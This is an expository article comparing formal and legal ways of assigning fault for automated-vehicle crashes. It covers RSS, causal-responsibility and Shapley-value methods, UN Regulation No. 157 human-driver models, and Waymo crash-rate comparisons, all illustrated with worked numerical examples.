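Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define an agent as responsible for an accident if it did not comply with its proper response. In a dangerous situation, the front car may brake no harder than 8 m/s². If it brakes harder and an accident follows, the basic rule puts it at fault, and a rear car that kept within every limit is not at fault.

The reason for braking does not affect who is at fault. Suppose a child has run into the road 33 metres ahead of the front car when its brakes take hold. The car would hit the child at about 35 km/h if it braked at 8 m/s², but would stop just under two metres short if it braked at 10 m/s². A driver who brakes at 10 m/s² to avoid the child is still at fault for the collision with the car behind.

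RSS requires a driver to prevent an accident if doing so would not cause another. This duty to evade does not excuse the front driver, because an evasive manoeuvre is legal only if it keeps to the same limit of 8 m/s². On a road where cars have priority, a driver who obeyed the limit and hit the child would have complied with RSS if the child ran out too late for the car to stop safely and no legal swerve was available.

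The same duty changes the verdict on the rear car, if its conditions hold:

- The situation must be dangerous, and the other car must have broken its own duty since the danger began. The front car did so by braking at 10 m/s².
- The manoeuvre must avoid a collision if the other car carries on as it is. If the front car keeps braking until it stops, a rear car braking at 5 m/s² stops 9.7 metres short.
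- The danger must be over by the end of a planning period. Two stationary cars need only about 0.7 metres between them under the distance formula, so 9.7 metres is ample. At 5 m/s², however, the gap becomes safe only after 3.6 seconds of braking. The paper leaves the length of the period open, and a shorter one would require harder braking.
- The manoeuvre must stay within the ordinary limits and respect the car's duties to everyone else. Braking at 5 m/s² does, since any car behind must already allow for 8.

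A legal manoeuvre was therefore available, but the rear car braked at only 4 m/s² and failed to carry one out. Both cars are now at fault. RSS cannot divide the fault between them, because its definition of fault depends only on whether each car complied.

The extended rule also depends on the front car's actual braking rate, which may be difficult for the rear car to determine. If the front car had been braking at 8 m/s², the minimum response would have been enough. A rear car whose sensors wrongly measured the rate as 8 m/s² would still be in breach, because the definition refers to the actual rate regardless of what the rear car could detect.

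### Cause, belief and cost

A breach can also be irrelevant to the crash. If the rear driver is asleep and never brakes, the cars will collide whether the front car brakes at 8 or at 10 m/s², but the front car is still responsible under the RSS definition. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues object that RSS does not explicitly consider causation, which courts normally require before they hold anyone responsible.

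The best-known formal account of degrees of causal responsibility comes from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They start from a model of how each event depends on others, and ask whether the outcome would have been different if one agent had acted differently. Sometimes it would have been different only if other things had changed as well. If k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent, and the agent's act was a cause at all, then

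$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Their standard example is an election. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six people who voted for the winner has responsibility 1, because any of them could have reversed the result by switching their vote. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before one voter's choice matters, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

In the worked collision, the crash depends directly on each driver's conduct without any other change, so k is zero and both drivers have responsibility 1. These values are not shares of a total, and they do not distinguish the driver who braked for a child from the one who braked too gently for no reason.

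Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the responsibility an agent should expect to bear, given what it believed before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 for the death and the others have none, but each of the ten has blame 1/10.

If the rear driver thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the front car was braking too hard for the minimum response to prevent a crash, the driver's blame for braking at only 4 m/s² is 0.01. The blame rises to 1 if the driver could plainly see how hard the front car was braking. Chockler and Halpern's definition works equally well with the beliefs that the driver ought to have had. Investigators would need that version for a driver who was looking at a phone, since otherwise inattention would be an excuse.

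Blame in this sense still ignores what it would have cost to act differently. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added cost in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). They compare the act a with each alternative a′. For one alternative, the degree of blameworthiness for an outcome φ is

$$\max\big(0,\; P(\varphi \mid a) - P(\varphi \mid a')\big)\times\frac{N-\max\big(0,\; c(a')-c(a)\big)}{N}.$$

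P is the probability the agent assigns to the outcome given each act, and c is the cost of the act. N is larger than any of the costs and controls how much cost can excuse the agent. The agent's overall blameworthiness is the highest value over all alternative acts.

To apply this to the collision with invented figures, let N be 100. The rear driver thinks there is a 90 per cent chance of a crash when braking at 4 m/s² and none at 5. Braking at 5 has an added cost of 1, for the discomfort, so the rear driver's blameworthiness is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. The front driver thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that braking at 10 m/s² will cause a collision behind. Braking at 8 would remove that risk, but the car would hit the child, at a cost of 90, so the front driver's blameworthiness is 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.03. With no child and nothing to gain from braking so hard, it would have been 0.3.

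This ranking matches what most people would say about the two drivers and reverses the result of the basic rule. However, it depends on N as well as on the estimates. Setting N to 1,000 raises the front driver's blameworthiness from 0.03 to 0.27 for the same incident.

A procedure can check whether a car obeyed a braking limit from a record of speeds and positions, but to check blameworthiness it also needs the agent's beliefs and an agreed scale of costs. An automated car can log its own estimates of where others were and what they would do, while a human driver can only try to remember them. But a planner that goes straight from camera images to steering commands may have no explicit estimates to log.

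### Intended and accidental collisions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention by asking whether the agent would have chosen the same act if it had not affected the outcome. The front driver would have braked just as hard with no car behind, so the driver did not intend the rear collision. A fraudster who brakes hard to provoke an insurance claim would have had no reason to brake if no car had been behind.

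Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, look for evidence of intention without access to the agent's reasons. They model the surroundings as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They then calculate the highest and lowest probability of a collision that the agent could have brought about by any way of acting. The difference between the two is the agent's *scope of agency*. If it is near zero, the agent had little influence and the record reveals little about what it was trying to do. If it is large, they compute

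$$\frac{P_{\text{actual}}-P_{\min}}{P_{\max}-P_{\min}},$$

which is close to 1 if the agent behaved almost as if a collision were its goal, and close to 0 if it did nearly everything possible to avoid one.

Before anyone has braked, a rear car that always makes the minimum response has a very low score. If one front car in a hundred brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car's chance of a crash is at most 1 per cent, whereas a driver who wanted a crash could almost guarantee one. Once the front car has stopped, the same rear car scores 1, because it will certainly crash if it keeps braking gently, although it could still avoid the crash. The score for that part of the record alone does not distinguish a program that follows a bad rule from one that deliberately rams people.

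To separate such cases, the researchers generate variations of the scene and check how the agent would behave in each. In their case study, this distinguished intentional from accidental traffic collisions. For the rear car, one useful variation would have the front car brake at 8 m/s² instead of 10. A rear car following the minimum rule would then stop just behind the front car, while one trying to hit it would brake later or not at all. To run this test, investigators must rerun the agent's decision-making, which they can do with software but not with a person.

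### Sharing fault among several agents

Insurers and investigators often want shares of fault that add up to the total. Two recent methods calculate them using the *Shapley value*, a game theory formula for dividing a joint result. Each agent's share is the average change in the result when it joins the group, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, use it to calculate a *degree of responsibility* from the record of a crash. For each moment on the record and each group of agents, they construct an alternative course of events:

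1. Everyone starts where they were at that moment.
2. The members of the group take the safest action available, while everyone else repeats what they did.
3. From the next moment on, everybody acts as safely as possible.

The method computes the probability of a crash in each case and adds these probabilities over all moments. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the total into shares and rescales them to sum to 1.

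Niu and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to recreate three types of crash from a US government catalogue. They divided the road into cells one vehicle long and one lane wide, and gave each vehicle at most four actions: move straight ahead, move ahead to the left, move ahead to the right, or stop.

| Simulated crash | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | Car that hit the pedestrian 1, other car 0 |
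| A car makes a U-turn and collides with an oncoming motorcycle, with a third vehicle in the motorcycle's lane | Car 0.5, motorcycle 0.5, third vehicle 0 |
| An SUV leaves a petrol station and merges into a truck | SUV 1, truck 0 |

The result in the pedestrian case is easy to defend. The motorcyclist's half share is harder to defend, because most people would expect a driver making a U-turn to wait for oncoming traffic. The motorcyclist receives half because either party could have prevented the crash by stopping, and the method doesn't account for right of way. The truck driver could presumably have braked too, but the truck scores zero because the researchers gave it no option in the model except to keep going.

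Surprisingly, the method assigns the rear car in the worked collision a degree of responsibility of 1 and the front car 0. The front car stops after 2.5 seconds. For another 1.8 seconds, until it is 7.8 metres away, the rear car can still avoid a crash by braking at 8 m/s². Because the method assumes that everyone behaves perfectly from each moment on, nothing either car does before that point makes the crash unavoidable. Only the rear car's failure to brake harder at the last possible moment does, since the front car cannot pull away with the child still in front of it.

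In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) also use the Shapley value, but they judge each agent's whole strategy. For any group of agents, they calculate the probability of the bad outcome if the members stick to their strategies and everyone else does their best to prevent it.

In one example, two cars approach an icy junction that has no priority rules, and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

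| Who sticks to not braking | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both cars | 1 |
| Only the car with good grip | 0.6 |
| Only the car with poor grip | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

The Shapley value gives the car with good grip

$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64,$$

and the other car 0.24 by the same calculation. The car that was better able to stop bears more of the responsibility for not trying. The two shares add up to 0.88, not 1. The missing 0.12 is the risk that both cars would have slid into the junction despite braking, and nobody is responsible for that. If both do brake and still collide, both have a responsibility of zero.

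Mu and Najib prove that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents who contribute equally receive equal shares, and that an agent who makes no difference receives none. They also show that a computer can calculate the shares using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, although this can still take a very long time.

They also suggest that agents could subtract a penalty for responsibility from their other rewards when deciding what to do. In their example, the cars settle on braking with probabilities 0.42 and 0.625. Those figures are unreliable because the formulas behind them assign no responsibility to either car when neither brakes, which contradicts the earlier responsibility values of 0.64 and 0.24.

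In the worked collision, this method assigns each car half the responsibility because either could have prevented the crash by changing its strategy. It does not matter that the rear car had the last chance to do so. The two Shapley methods thus give completely different results for the front car's breach. Even with an axiomatic formula for dividing responsibility, it is still necessary to decide what each agent might have done instead.

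George and colleagues measure something different, namely how far one agent's action reduces the choices open to another. They define an agent's feasible actions as those that do not lead to a collision. They compare the range of feasible actions that agent j actually had with the range it would have had if agent i had made its *move de rigueur*, the move that people would normally expect in the situation:

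$$\text{score}_{i\to j}=\frac{V_j(\text{expected move})-V_j(\text{actual move})}{V_j(\text{expected move})}.$$

V_j is the size of j's feasible range. The score is limited to values between −1 and 1. A positive score means i was assertive towards j, and a negative score means i was courteous.

When a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path in the simulation, it removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's options and scores 0.3. The pedestrian scores −0.1 for slowing down, which gives the robot more room. In a rear-end case, a car accelerates towards the one in front, which is slowing gently. The rear car scores 0.5 and the front car 0.2. The measure does not depend on a collision, so it also applies to near misses.

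An agent that slows down when its path crosses another's may stay in the other's way for longer, so slowing down is not always courteous. In the researchers' example, slowing down scores 0.1 and speeding up scores −0.2, where lower is more courteous. They criticise RSS for treating every departure from the proper response as a fault, even one that helps other people, and suggest using the proper response as the expected move instead.

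A simplified version of that suggestion works for the two cars. If the front car brakes at the expected 8 m/s², the rear car can avoid a crash by braking at anywhere from 4 to 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 instead, the rear car must brake at about 4.4 or more. This removes about a tenth of the rear car's options, so the front car scores 0.1. If the rear car brakes at the expected 5 m/s², the front car can safely brake at up to 10, but if the rear car brakes at 4, that limit falls to 8. This removes a fifth of the front car's options, so the rear car scores 0.2.

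These scores depend on which moves are expected. George and colleagues show this with one pedestrian walking towards two others, where the same movements count as courteous or assertive depending on whether the local custom is to yield, hold course or move left. They describe designing acceptable expected moves as an open challenge. The scores also leave out beliefs and motives, so a driver in front who brakes for a child gets the same score as one who brakes out of spite.

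### Blame from obligations

The causal methods need a model of what would otherwise have happened. *Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) assigns blame without such a model, deriving it from the duties that two agents have accepted. These duties are written in a *deontic* logic, which expresses what agents must, may and must not do.

In their setting, both agents act in step, and an action succeeds only if both attempt or enable it. Their example is a pair of factory robots that have to lift packages together. The rules of blame are as follows:

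- If a robot has an obligation to lift and does not try, that robot is to blame.
- If it tries and the other robot does not help, the other robot is to blame.
- If a robot has permission to go to its charger and the other blocks it, the one that blocks is to blame.
- If a robot does something forbidden and succeeds, it is to blame.

The logic also includes *reparations*, which are duties that take effect after a breach. If one robot fails to help with the lift, it gets a second chance, and the contract as a whole is broken only if that attempt fails too. A separate score counts each agent's breaches, including those later repaired.

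Kharraz and colleagues translate the contract into an automaton, a simple machine that moves from state to state as the agents act. It has separate end states for a breach by either agent, by both, and by neither. The last is for contracts that nobody could keep, such as one that requires and forbids the same action at the same moment. A program can therefore determine who is to blame from the record, or check in advance whether two given designs could reach a state of blame.

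Who gets the blame in the worked collision depends on how the drafters combine the same two duties. Suppose one duty forbids the front car to brake harder than 8 m/s² and the other requires the rear car to avoid a crash if it can. If the contract lists both duties separately, the front car gets all the blame, because blame goes to whichever car breaches the contract first. If the rear car's duty is a reparation for the front car's breach, the contract is violated only when the rear car fails, so the rear car gets the blame, though the front car's breach still counts as a mistake in its score.

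### Where the accounts break down

In the worked collision, each car's conduct was necessary for the crash, but in other cases either of two breaches would have been enough to cause the harm. George and colleagues simulate two agents that accelerate from opposite sides towards a third, which is stationary between them and cannot escape. If either attacker had held back, the other would still have hit the victim. Their measure gives both attackers a score of zero, because the other alone would have left the victim with just as few options. George and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend a measure of group responsibility for such cases.

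The table compares this case with the worked collision. The collision figures come from applying each method to the simplified example, as above.

| Account | Front car | Rear car | Each of the two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic RSS | At fault | Not at fault | At fault |
| RSS with the duty to evade | At fault | At fault | At fault |
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mu and Najib | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
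| Niu and colleagues | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| George and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |

A rule-based account handles the attackers well because each broke the rule regardless of what the other did. The Shapley methods also give a sensible answer here, but Niu and colleagues' shortcut for large numbers of agents would not. It first discards every agent whose change of action alone would not have lowered the risk. If both attackers pass the point of no return together, neither could have lowered the risk alone, so the shortcut would discard both and leave nobody responsible.

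A driver can also cause a crash without being in it. In the motorway case from RSS, where a car swerves and reveals a stationary vehicle, the car behind may hit that vehicle without breaking any rule. The car that swerved broke its duty towards the stationary vehicle but was not in the collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the accident may have no clearly responsible party.

Their theorem still holds, because somebody failed to comply, but it is hard to connect that failure to a crash between two other vehicles. Their definition does not require a causal link, so taken literally it would make the driver who swerved responsible, along with any speeding driver nearby. Chockler and Halpern's account supplies the link. If the car ahead had braked in good time, its follower would have braked too, so the crash depends on the driver who swerved.

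Niu and colleagues' method would probably blame the follower instead. The "safest action" in their alternative courses of events can depend on the positions of all the vehicles, including hidden ones. The follower could have braked if it had known about the stationary vehicle, so the method counts the failure to brake against it. The same problem would arise with a child behind a parked van. Niu and colleagues also leave for later work pile-ups that start with one driver's abrupt braking.

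Rules have the opposite weakness, because an agent can comply with them and still let an avoidable accident happen. Under basic RSS, the rear car does this when it rolls into a stationary car at 28 km/h with half its braking power unused. The duty to evade covers that case, but a driver can still comply while braking at no more than 8 m/s² and hitting a child whom harder braking would have saved. In another example from the RSS paper, a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light when an approaching car is too close to stop safely. If the car hits the pedestrian, it is not responsible.

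The methods that compare alternatives do not have this gap, because they count any accident an agent could have prevented. For the same reason, the motorcyclist receives half the responsibility for somebody else's U-turn. A designer who wants to blame bystanders for failing to make easy rescues, without blaming everyone who could have helped, needs some measure of how burdensome the rescue would have been. Of the accounts here, only Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's includes one.

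### Formal fault and legal liability

A finding of fault under any of these accounts does not establish legal liability. To win a negligence claim under the common law, an injured person normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates. A formal rule can help show breach, and a causal model can help show causation.

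Courts also judge breach differently, by asking what a reasonable person would have done in the circumstances, including emergencies. Few courts would call it negligent to brake as hard as possible for a child. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, under which a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The rear driver only had to press the brake pedal slightly harder, and so would probably fail this test despite having obeyed basic RSS. Courts usually treat obeying a safety rule as evidence of care but not as proof of it.

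When both drivers were careless, most American states let the court divide the damages between them by percentage. These percentages resemble the Shapley shares, but a jury can also consider anything the formulas omit, such as right of way and the reason for braking. An older doctrine, the "last clear chance" rule, was closer to Niu and colleagues' result. It let a careless claimant recover in full from a defendant who had the final opportunity to avoid the accident. Most states dropped the rule when they began to divide damages.

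Some legal systems require compensation without a finding of fault. In Germany, the registered keeper of a vehicle is generally liable for injuries that result from its operation, even if the driver was careful. British law makes the insurer compensate the victim when a vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

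An automated driver poses a further problem, because a program has no money and no legal duty of its own. Victims usually sue the manufacturer over a defective product, which can mean paying experts to find the flaw in a large body of software. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), William Widen and Philip Koopman propose that the law treat the automated system as a driver with the same duty of care as a human, and hold the manufacturer responsible for any breach. The victim would then need to show only that the car drove in a way that would be negligent for a person.

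On this approach, the court in the collision example would ask whether a careful human who saw the front car stop would have braked harder than 4 m/s², and almost anyone would have. A good overall safety record would not be a defence, just as a person who has driven carefully for thirty years is still liable for one careless moment.

Judging a self-driving car by the standard of a human driver may be too lenient if the car can watch every side at once and respond in half a second. It may also be too strict if the designers deliberately accepted an occasional crash that a person would have avoided in order to prevent many crashes that people cause. Ryan Abbott argues in *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) that manufacturers whose systems are safer than a reasonable person should face negligence claims instead of stricter product liability, as an incentive to automate. Abbott also thinks courts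 should start comparing human drivers with machines once machines drive better than people.

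## Setting the bar by a model human driver

The main alternative to a derived rule such as RSS is to simulate a competent and careful human driver, and to require the automated car to avoid every collision that the simulated driver avoids. A court can ask what a careful driver would have done once a crash has happened, but a regulator needs the answer before it approves a new type of car, so it relies on simulation.

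RSS limits how a car may accelerate and brake at each moment, whereas a model-driver standard specifies only the result, so manufacturers can choose how their cars achieve it. The model-driver standard also applies regardless of who created the danger. If another driver cuts in ten metres ahead and the automated car hits them, that driver is at fault under basic RSS, but the automated car still fails the model-driver standard if a competent human would have braked in time.

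### The driver in UN Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. It allows speeds up to 130 km/h, compared with 60 km/h in the original 2021 version. The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

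An annex gives guidance on which collisions are preventable. It deals with three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. In each, the dividing line is the simulated performance of a competent and careful human. The annex offers two models of this person. In "performance model 1", the driver responds to a cut-in as follows:

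1. The driver ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that much.
2. Recognising the risk takes 0.4 seconds.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking begins.
4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

The model driver never steers, and brakes only if the *time to collision* (the gap divided by the closing speed) is under two seconds. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* that the regulation gives no source for these values, although a Japanese industry document provides some of the background.

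Suppose that an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s when a car in the next lane, travelling at 15 m/s, starts to move across at a steady 1 m/s. Both cars are 1.8 metres wide and start in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide. The gap between them shrinks by 10 metres every second until the rear car brakes. If the model driver were at the wheel, the gap would shrink by these amounts:

| Stage | Time | Reduction in the gap |
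|---|---|---|
| The other car drifts 0.375 m | 0.375 s | 3.75 m |
| The driver recognises the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| The driver moves to brake | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | 3.1 s | 24.7 m |

If the gap is 30 metres when the other car begins to move across, the model driver avoids a collision with about 5 metres to spare. The collision is preventable, so the automated car must avoid it too. If the gap is 20 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 30 km/h. That collision is unpreventable, so an automated car that also crashes still meets this bar.

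The main text of the regulation contains a shorter test for cut-ins. It applies when the slower car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking, the time to collision is greater than

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where v_rel is the closing speed in m/s. The formula allows for 0.35 seconds of delay and braking at 6 m/s². In the example, it gives 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. The tyre reaches that point 1.15 seconds after the car starts to move, so the gap at the start must be at least 23.3 metres. This is close to the model driver's 24.7, because the formula's shorter delay begins later and its braking is gentler.

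### The Fuzzy Safety Model

A good driver who sees a slower car edging towards their lane may lift off the accelerator or brake lightly, and so avoid having to brake hard later. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre built the Fuzzy Safety Model to represent this kind of anticipation, and the 2023 regulation includes it as "performance model 2".

*Fuzzy logic* replaces a sharp line between safe and unsafe with a degree between 0 and 1. The model first checks whether the other car, if it keeps drifting, would enter the automated car's path before the automated car had driven past it. If so, the model computes two degrees of danger. The proactive one, PFS, is above zero if the car could not stop comfortably behind the other one after it braked hard. The critical one, CFS, is above zero if comfortable braking would not prevent a collision even if the other car simply kept its speed.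 Using the regulation's values of 4 m/s² for comfortable braking and 6 m/s² for maximum braking, the driver brakes at

$$b = \begin{cases} 4\times\text{PFS} & \text{if CFS} = 0,\\ 4 + 2\times\text{CFS} & \text{if CFS} > 0.\end{cases}$$

At the speeds in the example, PFS rises above zero when the gap falls below 85 metres and reaches 1 at 57 metres. CFS rises above zero at 20 metres and reaches 1 at just under 16. The driver responds 0.75 seconds after detecting the risk, and can detect it as soon as the other car starts to drift, without waiting for it to move 0.375 metres. This driver brakes more gently than the one in performance model 1, but starting earlier more than makes up for that. The Fuzzy Safety Model needs a gap of only 18.1 metres to avoid a collision, so it classifies the 20-metre collision as preventable.

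The regulation says that "guidance can be taken" from the two models but does not rank them. For any gap between 18.1 and 24.7 metres, the models give different answers on whether a competent and careful driver would have crashed.

### How the models compare with RSS

Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022), in *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, compared both models with the regulation's formula and RSS. The researchers work at the Joint Research Centre and designed the Fuzzy Safety Model themselves. They modelled RSS as a driver who responds after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 0.774 g. In the worked example, a driver with these settings needs a gap of 17.0 metres. Their RSS driver brakes for a car that cuts in too close, whereas the basic RSS response requires the car behind only to stop drifting sideways, so the results apply to a more careful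 driver than basic RSS demands.

The first simulations covered thousands of cut-ins, varying both cars' speeds, the gap and the sideways speed. RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided more collisions than the other two models when the gap was long and the other car moved across slowly, because they had time to anticipate the cut-in. RSS also caused some crashes that the other three models avoided. In these cases, the RSS car was about to pass a slower car that was drifting slowly towards it. It would have got past at constant speed, but it braked and was still alongside when their paths met. The Fuzzy Safety Model's first check avoids this mistake.

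The models differed less in the other situations. Performance model 1 and the Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every collision with a car that braked suddenly. RSS had a few collisions at very high speeds, when the front car braked much harder than the assumed limit of 6 m/s². When a car ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary obstacle, all three models avoided every collision at 60 km/h but not at higher motorway speeds. No driver can anticipate an obstacle hidden behind another vehicle, so the outcome depended on reaction time and braking.

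Mattas and colleagues then tested the models on drone recordings of German motorways. They picked out the 99 most severe cut-ins, in all of which the real drivers had avoided a collision, and counted how often each model would have crashed. They also ran the models on 243,897 pairs of cars that stayed in neighbouring lanes, where braking for the other car was unnecessary.

| Model | Crashes in 99 real cut-ins | Pairs with unnecessary braking |
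|---|---|---|
| Performance model 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Regulation's formula | 14 | 0 |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | 0 | 15,782 |
| RSS | 0 | 786 |

In the cut-ins where the first two models crashed, the real drivers braked earlier and never harder than 3 m/s². A bar set by either model is too low, because it would excuse crashes that ordinary people avoid with gentle braking.

However, some of the nine crashes may come from how the researchers set up performance model 1. Their driver recognised the risk only after the other car had moved a further 0.72 metres sideways. The regulation's 2023 text instead allows the driver 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk. A car moves 0.72 metres in that time only at a sideways speed of 1.8 m/s, the fastest in their simulations, so in slower cut-ins their driver reacted later than the regulation's would.

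The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. Nobody crashed in the recordings, so a model that classified every collision as preventable would also have scored 0 out of 99. The unnecessary braking is a drawback of anticipation. At the speeds in the example, the Fuzzy Safety Model brakes at 4 m/s² when a car 50 metres ahead drifts at 0.5 m/s within its own lane. Mattas and colleagues reply that the model's braking was mostly mild and resembled that of real drivers, who slowed at some point in 190,063 of the pairs, though often for other reasons. RSS braked far less often but much harder, and in one case slowed by 25 m/s.

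Olleja and colleagues tested both of the regulation's models on more dangerous situations. They reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a US study that had fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. In each, another driver had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked to avoid a crash. The researchers replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response.

Performance model 1 responded in 34 of the events and braked later than the human had in 27 of those. Its median delay across the 34 was half a second. The model crashed in three of them, all with the other car moving sideways quickly. A person reacts faster when the threat develops faster, but the model's delays are fixed. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, five times by more than two seconds. In one event it braked for a car two lanes away.

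Two-thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were probably average or somewhat less safe than average as drivers. That makes the late braking of performance model 1 hard to defend. The sample of events overstates the volunteers' performance because it includes only events in which they avoided a crash, but just three of the original 685 events were crashes.

Braking too early matters less in a benchmark than in a real car, because the model has no passengers, but it can still lead to wrong judgments about which crashes were preventable. Suppose a car drifts slightly in its lane, straightens up, and two seconds later swerves into the model's path. A model that braked at the first drift has already dropped back and avoids the crash, so the crash counts as preventable, even though a competent human would have ignored the drift and crashed.

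### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo (2022) introduced a model driver for a different purpose, which was to test its own cars against an ideal human. The company calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". This driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it outperforms any real population of drivers. The model covers the driver's response time and evasive action once a conflict has begun.

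*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the test, uses reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers over ten years in Chandler, Arizona. The simulations replaced the road user who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move, first with Waymo's software and then with the attentive-driver model. The software prevented a collision in 12 of the 16 conflicts, and the model in 10. The software removed 93 per cent of the risk of serious injury and the model 84 per cent, so the software left less than half as much risk. Injury risk was lower with the software than with the model in every event.

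A difference of two prevented collisions out of 16 is too small to establish much by itself. The consistent advantage in injury risk is better evidence, although it comes from simulations by the company's own researchers. The test also measures only the response to a conflict, because the modeled attentive driver starts from the automated car's speed and position just before it. If the software drove too fast past a row of parked vans, the model would start at that same speed, and the comparison would not reveal the mistake.

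Waymo introduced a new reference model for human collision avoidance in June 2026. Researchers elsewhere are also replacing fixed reaction delays. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) discusses evidence accumulation models, in which a driver acts once the evidence of danger reaches a threshold. Strong evidence reaches the threshold sooner, so the driver could respond quickly when a car cuts in fast and wait longer when one drifts slightly. The regulation's two models handle both cases badly.

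### What crash records add

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compares crashes involving driverless cars with those involving human drivers. The raw counts are not comparable, because companies have to report even trivial contacts involving automated cars, while state databases include only the human crashes that police recorded. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger therefore read the descriptions of the driverless crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They then compared crash rates per million miles for Waymo's driverless cars and for human drivers in the same areas and years.

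| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 68% lower |
| Running into the back of another vehicle | 91% lower |
| Being hit from behind | 40% lower |

The second row is the most direct measure of conduct, because a driver who keeps a sufficient distance and pays attention rarely hits the car in front. The third row depends more on the drivers behind, but it is still evidence against the worry that automated cars brake so unexpectedly that people keep hitting them.

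In a rear-end collision between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so human drivers' rates for the two should be roughly equal. On that assumption, the two figures imply that Waymo's cars were hit from behind nearly seven times for each time they rear-ended another car.

The comparison may understate the difference, because people fail to report some crashes that a reasonable person would report, and those are missing from the human figures but not from Waymo's. However, judging which crashes are reportable is subjective, and the researchers say that reading every description will become impractical as fleets grow. Using other measures, Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer in which an airbag deployed over its 220 million miles to March 2026, though all those miles were on city roads that the company had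 mapped beforehand.

These records do not show that the cars match a competent and careful driver. The human figures include drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, so a car could crash far less often than average and still do worse than an attentive driver in some situations. Like Waymo's own tally, a crash rate also cannot show what happened in a single crash. Investigators would have to reconstruct the crash and compare the car's response with a rule or a model driver.

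### Vagueness, faster machines and other roads

"Competent and careful" gives little guidance until someone turns it into numbers. The phrase is nevertheless now used beyond lane keeping. UN Regulation No. 185, part of what Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* describes as the first global framework for these vehicles, applies it to automated driving generally. Under a British proposal of May 2026 for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), which explains the UN rules, manufacturers would be asked to state how they determine and apply the concept. Another proposal for the same document adds that no single approach is presumed to be better.

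Defenders of the human bar can reply that RSS also depends on numbers that can't be derived mathematically, such as how hard the front car may brake, and that anyone can run a published driver model and get the same result. This defense works if the regulator chooses the model. It is weaker if each manufacturer may choose its own, because a company could pick a model under which the crashes its cars are likely to have would count as acceptable. An authority would then have to judge the model as well as the car.

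A human bar may also be too low for a machine. Suppose that, in the worked example, an automated car waits for the same 0.375 metres of drift, but then starts to brake after 0.3 seconds instead of 1.15. With the same brakes, it needs a gap of 16.2 metres instead of 24.7. Under performance model 1, a crash at any gap in between would be excusable, even though the car could have braked in time to avoid it.

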